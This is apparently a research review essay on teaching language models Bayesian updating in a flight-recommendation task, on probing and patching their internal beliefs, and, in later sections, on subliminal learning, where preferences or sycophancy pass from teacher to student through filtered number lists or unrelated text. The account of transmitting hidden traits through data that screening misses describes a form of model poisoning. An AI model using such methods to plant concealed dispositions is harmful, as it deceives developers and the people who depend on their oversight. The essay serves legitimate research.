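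In theory, a student could learn the same thing from the oracle's answers. A perfect learner reproduces the statistics of its training text, so with unlimited data the student would learn how probable each flight is given the user's earlier choices, which is the Bayesian prediction.

The likely problem is noise. After one round, even the program picks the user's next flight only 58% of the time. In the other 42% of cases the oracle recommends a flight that the program would not have chosen from the evidence, and the student has no way to see why. It has to average over many such cases to find the rule. The Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, by contrast, follow from the earlier choices, so every example after the first round demonstrates the rule. (In the first round all flights tie under a uniform prior.)

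Qiu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they did test whether wrong answers help by preventing overfitting. They trained Gemma on the oracle's answers after replacing 40% of them with a random wrong flight. This student reached 45%, compared with 61% for the one trained on the unaltered answers, so errors don't help in themselves. The result also fits the noise explanation, because the oracle's answers match the program's picks about 60% of the time, and the random replacements would lower that to about 44%.

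Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement from more training examples. If noise were the whole problem, more data should have helped the oracle's students. The researchers don't specify whether they tried more examples with both teachers.

Another experiment suggests that predictable teachers are easier to learn from. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to work out hidden logic circuits by asking about their outputs. Some students imitated an exact Bayesian program and others an approximate one. Both programs solved every test case, but students of the approximate program solved 92% and students of the exact program 64%. Li and colleagues suspect this was because the exact program's choices among equally good questions were harder to predict. When the students wrote out the teacher's beliefs before each question, the scores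 rose to 93% and 84%.

A student can also learn to do well without a Bayesian teacher. Hwang and colleagues had each model write and revise hypotheses about what the user wanted, then trained it to match the predictions it made when it could see the user's next message. This raised accuracy on the flight task to 62–76%, but the study used different models and longer conversations, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from Bayesian teaching.

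### Transfer to hotels and shopping

Qiu and colleagues tested the students on two tasks they hadn't seen in fine-tuning. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, and its features are distance to downtown, price, rating and amenities. The shopping task uses real product descriptions, and each user has goals such as finding a machine-washable shirt. It would be hard to write a Bayesian Assistant for the shopping task because the possible preferences are too many and too hard to list. This table gives accuracy after five rounds.

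| Task | Model | Original | Oracle-taught | Bayesian-taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels | Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels | Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping | Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping | Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping | Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Models fine-tuned directly on shopping did better still, at 81% to 84%. In shopping, Qwen scored three points higher with Bayesian teaching than with oracle teaching, but the difference was not statistically significant.

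A prior over flight preferences is useless for choosing shirts, so the students must have learned something more general. They learned, in part, to update better. Between the first and fifth rounds of shopping, the original Gemma improved by 8 points and the Bayesian-taught Gemma by 14. But the taught model was already 13 points ahead after the first round. Some of that lead may come from practice with the format, since in all three tasks the model picks one of three options and then sees the right one.

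The skill may not extend much further. Li and colleagues trained students on two of three puzzles (circuits, film recommendations and word guessing) and tested them on the third, where they did no better than the untrained model. These puzzles have less in common than flights and hotels do, and the students also had to choose which questions to ask.

### The teacher's prior or only its updating

Knowing what the students expected before training helps show whether they took over the teacher's prior. Van Steenkiste and Linzen write that untrained models often fall back on simple heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The evidence in the original paper is more mixed. Before seeing any choices, Gemini 1.5 Pro reported that users would probably prefer cheaper, shorter and earlier flights. Gemma mostly reported that users would have no preference, apart from a moderate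 one for fewer stops, and Qiu and colleagues warn that Gemma may not use the prior it states. The paper does describe a habit of always choosing the cheapest flight, but in the people who acted as assistants. Even among them, the cheapest flight was the most popular recommendation in only two of the three rounds the paper prints.

Better evidence comes from 500 people who acted as users. The original models predicted these people's choices well from the start but then did not improve. Gemma scored around 60% on simulated users with the same preferences, compared with 37% on all 624 simulated users. Most of the 500 people preferred cheap flights, so Gemma's prior does seem to match a typical traveller's preferences, though this result can't isolate the effect of price from that of the other features.

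The original Gemma's accuracy fell by about 10 points for each unit of distance between a user's preferences and its stated prior. After either kind of teaching, distance from the taught model's own stated prior made almost no difference to accuracy. Teaching also removed a useful expectation. When Qiu and colleagues tested the models on the 500 people's stated preferences, the original Gemma was the most accurate before the first interaction, but the Bayesian-taught model overtook it later.

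So teaching changed Gemma's prior about new users, but the new prior did not necessarily come from the teacher's. Both sets of training conversations contain all 624 users equally often, so a student could learn from the conversations themselves that unusual preferences are common.

Varying the teacher's prior is a more direct approach. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on three versions of the Bayesian Assistant:

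| Teacher's prior | Student after round 1 | Student after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 57% | 76% |
| Gemma's own stated prior | 51% | 71% |
| The opposite of Gemma's stated prior | 50% | 66% |

All three students did far better than the original model, so a student can learn to update even from a teacher with the wrong prior. The second and third did worse than the first, perhaps because they inherited a biased prior or because the biased teachers gave them poorer examples. Qiu and colleagues don't report how accurate the biased teachers were, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

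The gap between 71% and 66% suggests that Gemma's own expectations also mattered, and that it learned more easily from a teacher that shared them. Every simulated user has an exact opposite, so two teachers with mirror-image priors should be equally accurate on average. If the opposite prior was a true mirror image, the gap must come from Gemma or from chance.

The students' first-round recommendations, made before they have any evidence, would show whether they inherited their teacher's prior. If a teacher's prior favours expensive flights, a student that inherited it should start by recommending expensive ones. This doesn't show up in average accuracy, because every user who wants a cheap flight has a counterpart who wants an expensive one.

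The students didn't copy the update rule exactly either. The Bayesian Assistant rules out any set of preferences that conflicts with a single choice, so one careless choice can eliminate the user's true preferences. When 10% to 60% of simulated users' choices were flights they didn't prefer, the Bayesian-taught Gemma was more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant. Bayesian-taught students were also better at predicting the choices of real people, which matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time. The students seem to have learned a less strict rule, so they do better with inconsistent users but learn less from very informative choices.

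The students' stated beliefs didn't always match their recommendations. Qiu and colleagues asked each student to rate the user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5 and computed the best flight from the ratings. For the Bayesian-taught Gemma and Llama, this flight was right 72% of the time, close to the accuracy of their direct recommendations. For Qwen it was right only 36% of the time, although Qwen's direct recommendations were right 68% of the time. Gemma showed the opposite mismatch when it was trained only to state the user preferences to which the teacher assigned the highest probability. Its stated beliefs then led to the right flight 79% of the time, but its direct recommendations were right only 55% of the time. To find beliefs that a student acts on but can't report, researchers have to look in its activations, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did with these students.

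## Beliefs read from inside the Bayesian-taught student

Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the activations of two Gemma 2 9B students from the flight task, one taught by the Bayesian Assistant and one by the oracle, to test whether either shares the teacher's beliefs as well as its answers. Because the Bayesian Assistant is a program, the researchers knew its exact beliefs about each user after each choice and could search the students' activations for them.

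### Four requirements

They set four requirements for a student that is Bayesian on the inside as well as in its answers:

1. **It acts like the teacher.** It recommends the flights that the Bayesian Assistant would.
2. **It represents the teacher's beliefs.** Its activations carry the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives to the user's possible preferences.
3. **It uses those beliefs.** If a researcher changes the encoded belief, the recommendation changes to match.
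4. **It turns beliefs into choices correctly.** It recommends the flight with the highest expected utility, which is the average score over all possible preferences, weighted by their probabilities.

In symbols, the expected utility of a flight is

$$\text{EU}(\text{flight}) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\,(\text{flight}\cdot\theta) = \text{flight}\cdot\bar\theta$$

Here θ is one possible set of preferences, and θ̄ is the average preference on each feature. The dot stands for the scoring formula from the flight task. The recommendation depends only on the averages, so a student that puts all its probability on a price preference of −0.5 should recommend the same flight as one that splits its probability equally between −1 and 0.

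On the first requirement, the Bayesian-taught student agrees with the teacher more often than the oracle-taught student does (84% against 69%) and tracks the teacher's uncertainty more closely. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread across the three flights. The entropy of the Bayesian-taught student's probabilities had a correlation of 0.61 with the teacher's, compared with 0.30 for the oracle-taught student.

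Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever order the evidence comes in, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also shuffled the first four rounds. Neither student's agreement with the teacher changed significantly. This is a fairly weak test, because a student could change many of its answers when the order changes and still have the same average agreement. Comparing each conversation with its own shuffled version would be a stricter test.

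### Linear probes and what they can miss

To test the second requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes. A probe of this kind takes the vector of activations *h* at one layer and one position in the text, and turns it into probabilities for the five possible preferences on a feature:

$$q = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Training the probe adjusts *W* and *b* to bring *q* close to the teacher's belief, while the student's weights stay fixed. If the probe does well on new conversations, a simple formula can extract information about the belief from the activations.

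The probe may have learned the task itself, without much help from the network. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label words by part of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*.

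Tsvilodub and colleagues report that their probes are selective. They also trained probes on the original Gemma, which was given the same conversations but had not been trained on the flight task. If a probe could infer the user's preferences itself from the text information left in the activations, it should also succeed on the original Gemma.

Control tasks don't address the other weakness of probes, which is that the network may not use the information a probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe of one such network still identified the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on ordinary sentences. Much of the tense information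 came from word vectors that earlier training had produced.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a similar gap in transformers that had learned to close nested brackets. Probes could recover how deeply each bracket was nested, but removing the probes' directions hardly affected accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. Other interventions suggested that attention does use the depth information, so removing a probe's directions can fail to show that a model uses what the probe decodes.

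Sometimes the fault lies in how researchers fit the probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied a small transformer whose correct Bayesian belief they could compute exactly. For a probe that predicts a number, the weight on each principal direction of the activations is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

where *n* is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction that barely varies can get an enormous weight. For example, a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 give a weight of 10, while a direction with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 2 gets only 0.5. Setting λ/*n* to 0.1 changes these weights to 0.01 and 0.48.

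The penalized probe was a better guide to what the network used, even though its squared error in decoding the belief was about forty times that of the probe without a penalty. When Emneby and colleagues edited the activations along the unpenalized probe's directions, the network's predictions hardly changed. Edits based on the penalized probe changed the predictions almost exactly as the new belief required.

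### Where the teacher's beliefs appear

Tsvilodub and colleagues read the Gemma students' fifth-round activations at the user's fourth choice, the end of the prompt, and the position where the student names a flight. The table gives the best results from any layer. Lower is better for the two divergences.

| What the probe estimates | Bayesian-taught | Oracle-taught |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's belief before the last choice (KL divergence) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
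| Teacher's belief after the last choice (KL divergence) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Change in belief after the fourth choice (correlation) | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Teacher's recommendation (share correct) | 87% | 71% |

A uniform guess diverges from the belief before the last choice by 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. Averaged over the four features, the probes remove about 60% of that divergence for the Bayesian-taught student and 40% for the oracle-taught one. For the original Gemma, they do no better than the uniform guess, so fine-tuning must have added the information. In both students, it becomes decodable between layers 15 and 25 of 42.

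The divergence is higher for the belief after the last choice, as expected, because all three reading positions come before the user makes that choice. The probe has to estimate a belief that depends on information not yet in the student's input. By the martingale property, its best possible estimate is the belief from before the choice.

The third row is meant to measure the likelihood, but a change in belief also depends on the prior. A choice that would sway an undecided assistant barely moves one that is already certain. The two students score similarly on this measure anyway.

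Tsvilodub and colleagues did not find that the student's choice probabilities were further from the teacher's in conversations where its decoded belief was further off. This seems to count against the idea that the beliefs drive the recommendations, but KL divergence may be the wrong measure here. It penalizes a probe that puts all its probability on −0.5 when the teacher splits its probability between −1 and 0, although both beliefs lead to the same recommendation. How much an error matters also depends on the flights on offer, since a slightly wrong belief doesn't change the recommendation when one flight is clearly best.

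### Replacing a belief inside the student

Activation patching tests directly whether a network uses what it encodes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves some of its activations, and substitutes them for the corresponding activations while the model processes the Colosseum sentence. If the answer moves towards "Paris", those activations carry landmark information that the model uses. The two sentences differ only in the landmark, so the test doesn't cover what they share, such as the language and the question.

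Tsvilodub and colleagues wanted to insert a belief such as "this user prefers short flights", for which no single sentence would do. They proceeded as follows:

1. For each feature and direction, such as long or short duration, they picked the 500 training conversations in which the teacher held that belief most strongly.
2. They averaged the student's activations over these conversations, separately for each layer. The result is a prototype of a student that holds the belief.
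3. In a new conversation, they blended the prototype into the student's activations at the token for the user's fourth choice and the next 32 tokens, in eight successive layers.
4. They gave the Bayesian Assistant the same new belief about that feature and compared the two recommendations.

The blend is

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,v$$

where *h* is the student's own activation, *v* is the prototype and α is 0.5. Half strength is stronger than it sounds. Each layer passes its activations on to the next, so after eight blends whatever the positions held at the start has a weight of 0.5⁸, or 1/256. The layers can add some of it back by attending to the rest of the conversation.

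The new belief changed the teacher's recommendation in 31% to 38% of conversations. The student should switch to the teacher's new choice in those conversations and keep its recommendation in the others. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the success rates on the two groups, so a student that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5.

The Bayesian-taught student scored 0.77 when Tsvilodub and colleagues patched layers 18 to 25. The oracle-taught student scored 0.52, or 0.54 in the paper's breakdown by feature. A random vector of the same size barely changed the Bayesian-taught student's answers, so the effect depends on the prototype's content and not just on the disturbance.

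When the teacher switched to a new flight and the Bayesian-taught student didn't switch to the same one, the student usually kept its old recommendation. It changed its recommendation in 66% of the cases where the new belief differed least from the old one, and in 88% of the cases where the two differed most. When it changed, it picked the teacher's new choice about 84% of the time.

The size of the edit had a large effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues tuned the settings on conversations where the new belief was a preference for long flights:

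| Positions after the fourth choice | Layers | Strength (α) | Changed as the teacher did | Correctly left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 28% | 98% |
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 89% |
| 32 | 8 | 0.25 | 44% | 95% |
| 32 | 8 | 0.5 | 82% | 85% |
| 32 | 8 | 1 | 96% | 76% |

The student seems to spread its belief over many positions, since editing only a few positions weakens the effect more than editing only one layer. Stronger edits produce more of the right changes but also more wrong ones. The prototype may be overwriting what the student believes about the other three features, which stay the same in the teacher's edited belief. If so, 0.77 understates how well the student uses its beliefs.

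In the random-vector control, blending random numbers into eight layers should destroy most of the belief stored at those positions, yet the student's answers hardly changed. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish activations that are sufficient to produce a behaviour from those that are necessary for it. The inserted belief is often sufficient to change the recommendation, but the belief normally stored there doesn't seem necessary for making one, perhaps because the student can work it out again from the earlier rounds.

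In the upper layers the belief was still decodable, but patching it had no effect. The student may nevertheless use the belief, since attention could already have carried the information to the position where the student names a flight, leaving an unused copy behind.

Blended activations can also differ from anything the student would produce by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common kinds of patching push activations outside their natural range. They showed that these activations can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use and still produce the expected answer. This is a reason for caution when one averaged vector replaces half of the activation at 32 different tokens, though it doesn't invalidate the patching result.

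A half-strength blend may not represent a belief halfway between the two. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution and found that its activations for different means lie along a curve. When they moved the activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for 700, the predictions at the midpoint were centred near 500 but much too spread out. Moving the activations along the curve gave predictions closer to the right shape.

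### Exchanging beliefs between students

The oracle-taught student may have scored 0.52 because its beliefs are poor or because it doesn't use them. To find out which, Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted each student's prototypes into the other.

| Student that makes the recommendation | With its own prototypes | With the other student's |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian-taught | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Oracle-taught | 0.52 | 0.61 |

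Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the students differ in both the quality of their beliefs and how they use them. If only the quality differed, the oracle-taught student should have reached 0.77 with better beliefs, but it didn't. Nor did the Bayesian-taught student stay at 0.77 with worse beliefs, as it should have if the students differed only in how they use beliefs.

They also inserted the Bayesian-taught student's prototypes for flight duration and number of stops into the original Gemma, which scored 0.52, so it hardly responded to a belief it hadn't formed itself. This fits Qiu and colleagues' earlier finding that writing the teacher's beliefs into the prompt barely helped the original Gemma.

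A simpler explanation for part of the drop to 0.61 is that the two students may encode the same belief slightly differently. They started from the same weights, but fine-tuning changed each one separately. A prototype would then lose some of its meaning in the exchange, even if both students had equally good beliefs and used them equally well. Qiu and colleagues ran Bayesian teaching three times, so it should be possible to test this by exchanging beliefs between two Bayesian-taught students. If the score fell there too, mismatched encodings would explain part of the drop.

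The comparison is also slightly biased against the oracle-taught student because, as Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge, they chose the layers, positions and strength that worked best on the Bayesian-taught student. A separate search might have found settings at which the oracle-taught student responds more.

### Feeding decoded beliefs into the teacher's rule

The remaining requirement concerns the step from belief to choice. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested it with a hybrid that combines the student's beliefs with the Bayesian Assistant's decision rule. They used the probes to decode the student's belief about each feature, calculated the average preferences, and picked the flight with the highest expected utility.

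Suppose there are only two features, price and duration, and the teacher recommends flight A. The student recommends flight B.

| Flight | Price (0 to 1) | Duration (0 to 1) | Score if the averages are −0.6 and −0.2 | Score if they are −0.2 and −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | **−0.24** | −0.56 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.50 | **−0.22** |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

If the student's decoded averages are −0.6 for price and −0.2 for duration, the hybrid picks A, so the student had a good enough belief but failed to use it. If the averages are −0.2 and −0.6, the hybrid also picks B, so the belief itself was wrong. Sun and colleagues similarly separated the loss from a wrong belief from the loss from not acting on a belief, but they asked the model for its belief instead of decoding it.

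| Model | Student | Hybrid's agreement with the teacher | Gain over the student's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Bayesian-taught | 86% | 2 points |
| Gemma | Oracle-taught | 78% | 9 points |
| Llama | Bayesian-taught | 86% | 3 points |
| Llama | Oracle-taught | 82% | 10 points |
| Qwen | Bayesian-taught | 80% | 7 points |
| Qwen | Oracle-taught | 74% | 6 points |

The Bayesian-taught Gemma chooses almost as well as the teacher's own rule would if applied to the same decoded beliefs. The oracle-taught Gemma encodes information that it doesn't use in its recommendations. It disagrees with the teacher on 31% of recommendations, and a perfect decision rule would remove only 9 percentage points of that, so most of the disagreement comes from its beliefs.

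The two Gemma results may be less clear than they look, because a probe trained on the teacher's beliefs can pick up useful information in the oracle-taught student that the student itself never uses as a belief about the user. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using a probe that tells true statements from false ones. Only about 12% of the internal features most closely aligned with the probe were also among those that most affected the model's answer. The oracle-taught student's 9 points could therefore reflect what a well-trained probe can extract, rather than beliefs the student holds but doesn't use.

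Similar accuracy also doesn't prove that the student and the hybrid make the same choices. With agreement rates of 84% and 86%, they could differ on as many as 30% of conversations if their mistakes never coincided. The divergence between the hybrid's choice probabilities and the student's is 0.11 for the Bayesian-taught Gemma and 0.35 for the oracle-taught one, which suggests that the Bayesian-taught student follows its decoded beliefs more closely. The most useful number would be how often the hybrid predicts the student's *wrong* recommendations, because the hybrid should repeat those errors if wrong beliefs cause them.

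### As Bayesian as its beliefs allow

According to the paper's title, Bayesian fine-tuning makes language models "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow". For Gemma, this claim depends largely on the 2-point gain, which in turn depends on how much the probes can decode. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that a linear probe gives only a lower bound on what the activations contain. If a better probe raised the hybrid's agreement with the teacher to 95%, the same student would look much worse at using its beliefs, even though its behaviour had not changed.

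Their verdict is more guarded than their title. They credit both students with acting like the teacher and representing its beliefs. They give the Bayesian-taught student partial marks for using those beliefs and for turning them into choices, and fail the oracle-taught student on both. I think the partial marks are right for Gemma but generous for Qwen. Patching had almost no effect on the Bayesian-taught Qwen, and the teacher's decision rule helped that model slightly more than it helped the oracle-taught Qwen. Patching worked less well for Llama than for Gemma, but their hybrid results were similar.

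How the student arrives at its beliefs is less clear. The teacher can update after every round, or it can wait and combine all the evidence at the end:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{4 choices}) \propto P(\text{choice}_4 \mid \theta)\, P(\theta \mid \text{3 choices})$$

$$P(\theta \mid \text{4 choices}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{4} P(\text{choice}_i \mid \theta)$$

The two calculations give the same posterior, but they need different information to flow through the network. Updating after each round needs only the previous belief and the latest choice, while combining everything at the end needs access to all the choices at once. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some of the Bayesian-taught student's attention links so that only one of the calculations remained possible.

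Agreement with the teacher fell from 84% to 68% with only the all-at-once route, and to 56% with only the round-by-round route. Blocking the same number of links at random lowered it to between 28% and 38%, roughly chance. The student thus seems closer to combining the evidence at the end, which suits a transformer because each further step of a round-by-round calculation would need a higher layer. But agreement fell substantially under both restrictions, so the student may use a mixture of the two routes, or it may perform badly when links are missing, which never happened in training. The round-by-round restriction also did more harm in Llama and Qwen, but by a smaller margin.

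Tsvilodub and colleagues list other limits. They studied one highly structured task, and their edits changed only the belief the student held before the last round. The hybrid replaces the student's decision step with the teacher's, so it can't show how the student itself calculates expected utility. The probes also read the belief only after four choices, so they can't show whether the student adopted the teacher's uniform prior about new users. Probing the student's activations before the first choice would help answer that.

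The evidence is stronger for much smaller networks. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) reports on transformers with about 4,000 parameters, trained on symbols that share a hidden cause. If each of two symbols matches the cause 80% of the time, one symbol gives odds of 4 to 1 about the cause, and two that agree give 16 to 1. The networks represented these odds internally, even for some combinations they had never seen in training. When Mohammadpour and Franke changed the represented belief, the predictions for the related symbols shifted together as Bayes' rule requires.

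A similar test on the flight student would insert a belief before one of the user's choices, then show the student that choice. If the student updates by Bayes' rule, its next recommendation should reflect the inserted belief and the new evidence in the same proportions as the teacher's would.

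## Traits a student absorbs from unrelated data

The flight students learned travellers' preferences from conversations about flights, but a student can also pick up a preference from data unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) telling it to love owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

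Anyone who read the training data would see only numbers. When Cloud and colleagues put many of the examples into a model's prompt, the model could not identify the animal through in-context learning, even though fine-tuning on the same data changes a model's preference.

Data other than numbers can also transmit traits. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, passed on animal preferences through lists of colours, minerals and first names, and through summaries of news stories. The strength varied a lot. Summaries transmitted a preference for whales almost perfectly but did not transmit one for giraffes. Words are also harder to filter than numbers. When a teacher with a preference for lions was asked to continue lists of first names, it kept producing Lionel, Leo and Leon, and a second model that screened the lists rejected more than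 three quarters of them.

### Why teacher and student usually need the same base model

The effect normally disappears when teacher and student start from different models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers generated by a Qwen2.5-7B that favored cats. When the student was also Qwen2.5-7B, the rate at which it named cats rose from 2.0% to 67.7%, averaged over six runs that varied widely. In four other sizes of Qwen2.5, the same numbers changed the rate by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

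Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher is the base model plus a small change in weights, Δ. On any input, its outputs differ from the untrained student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how much each output changes with each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the step size. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the step by Δ:

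$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J \Delta) = \eta \,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. This is no longer guaranteed if the two models start from different weights. In a small demonstration, a teacher network learned to classify handwritten digits, and a student learned only to match three extra outputs not used for classification. The student still classified more than half of the digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

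This argument doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because a teacher that gets its preference from a prompt has the same weights as the untrained student. The student has to reproduce the effects of the missing prompt by changing its weights, and the theorem doesn't describe how.

The rule about a shared base has exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered questions on many subjects. Another exception is Logit-Linear Selection, a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that uses existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of generating new data. It measures how much a prompt such as "You are extremely sycophantic" increases a model's preference for the preferred answer in each pair. Training on the highest-scoring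 pairs makes other models more sycophantic too, although the pairs look unrelated to flattery. Both exceptions use ordinary language, which different models understand in similar ways, while their associations with random numbers probably have much less in common.

### A prompt that works like a steering vector

Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector. To measure the prompt's effect on the teacher, they ran the base model on number prompts with a cat-loving system prompt and with a neutral one, and averaged the difference in activations. To measure the effect of training, they compared the student with the base model, using the neutral prompt for both:

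$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \text{average}\big[h_{\text{base}}(\text{cat prompt}) - h_{\text{base}}(\text{neutral prompt})\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \text{average}\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt}) - h_{\text{base}}(\text{neutral prompt})\big]$$

Here *h* stands for the activations. As training went on, the student's vector turned towards the teacher's. For students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions) stayed at about 0.1.

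A student can learn such a vector from numbers because adding the vector to a model makes it talk about cats and also, for no meaningful reason, makes some numbers slightly more likely. Filtering the data removes mentions of cats but leaves the slight changes in the numbers. The student can reproduce those changes by learning the vector, which also gives it the love of cats.

If this is right, adding the teacher's vector to the base model should help it predict the teacher's numbers. Adding it lowered the average loss per token from 0.727 to 0.682, about a third of the improvement from restoring the cat prompt.

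Blank and colleagues also tested whether the vectors cause the preference, both for a prompted teacher and for one trained to prefer cats on 400 questions and answers. The second teacher's students named cats only 19.2% of the time, and the percentages in its column are shares of that figure.

| Test | Prompted teacher | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Generate numbers by adding the teacher's vector to the base model, then train a student on them | Student acquires the preference | 50% of the preference |
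| Remove the teacher's vector while the teacher writes numbers, then train a student on them | Nearly all of the effect disappears | No transfer |
| Add the student's vector to the base model | Preference rises clearly | 58% of the preference |
| Remove the student's vector from the student | Over half of the effect disappears | Over 80% disappears |

The tests give good evidence that these vectors are a cause of the preference, but weaker evidence that they are the whole cause. Blank and colleagues accept that part of the effect remains unexplained. They also chose the layer and strength separately for each test, and in several tests they edited every layer. Their phrase "a single steering vector" can therefore refer to edits at many layers at once.

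The account predicted which traits would transfer. For 16 animals, the more strongly the teacher's vector could steer the base model, the more the students tended to acquire the preference (a rank correlation of 0.75). Steering could not induce a preference for four animals, including raccoons and frogs, and students didn't acquire those preferences either. Blank and colleagues then replaced the system prompt with random vectors that had no recognisable meaning. Students learned those too, so subliminal learning may be an easily noticed case of a more general process.

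Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found a similar effect in Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text. After training on numbers alone, students represented unrelated pictures as slightly more like pictures of the teacher's favourite thing. Adding a student's average change in activations to the base model produced the same kind of shift, at 211% of its size in the student.

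It is less clear which kinds of training are needed for a trait to transfer. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. When Blank and colleagues trained all the weights, students of three different models acquired no preference. Yet Amjith and colleagues trained all the weights of two students on numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats. An image generator that used these students to process its prompts then drew cats 21 percentage points more often than before.

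### Tokens, noise and a disagreement about prompts

Other researchers have looked for the signal in the numbers themselves. Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some tokens are entangled, so raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. In their example, making "owl" more likely also made "087" more likely, and a prompt containing "087" could make the model favour owls. Schrodi and colleagues then removed entangled tokens from the training data and found that preferences still transferred. They traced the effect to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. Ignoring those positions in training mostly stopped the transfer. This result fits well with the steering account, because divergence tokens are where the signal lies in the data and the steering vector describes what a student learns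 from it.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tests whether the link between animals and numbers is meaningful. It would be if, for example, a cat-loving teacher wrote more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe reasoned that random noise in the weights would obscure meaningful links but add to accidental ones. When they put the same noise into teacher and student, the rise in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. Accidental links would also explain why teacher and student need a common base. However, they tried only one version of this test, and it shows that adding accidental links strengthens the effect, not that such links produce it in an unaltered model.

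Some of Hadley and Gultepe's other results conflict with those of Blank and colleagues. They used two kinds of cat-loving teacher, one with a system prompt and one with a cat vector added at a single layer. The activations of the steered teacher's students shifted along that vector, most strongly at the layer where it had been added to the teacher, but those of the prompted teacher's students did not. Hadley and Gultepe then froze the student's weights and trained only a steering vector at one layer. This worked better than LoRA on the steered teacher's numbers but failed on the prompted teacher's.

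The two teams defined the vector differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues measured the shift that the teacher's prompt caused while the teacher was writing numbers. A prompt also changes the activations at every layer, and one vector at one layer may be too little to imitate that. I suspect a prompted student learns a set of related shifts across many layers. If so, "steering vector" would describe the average change well, but not exactly what the student learned.

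### The acquired preference as a changed prior

The question "What is your favourite colour?" contains no evidence for any particular colour, so a model's probabilities for the possible answers are a prior. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training changes this prior for every answer on a list, not only for the one the teacher loves. They gave teachers 30 different colours to love, trained a student on each teacher's output, and calculated for each answer

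$$\text{gain} = \text{average over questions of } \log \frac{p_{\text{student}}(\text{answer})}{p_{\text{base}}(\text{answer})}$$

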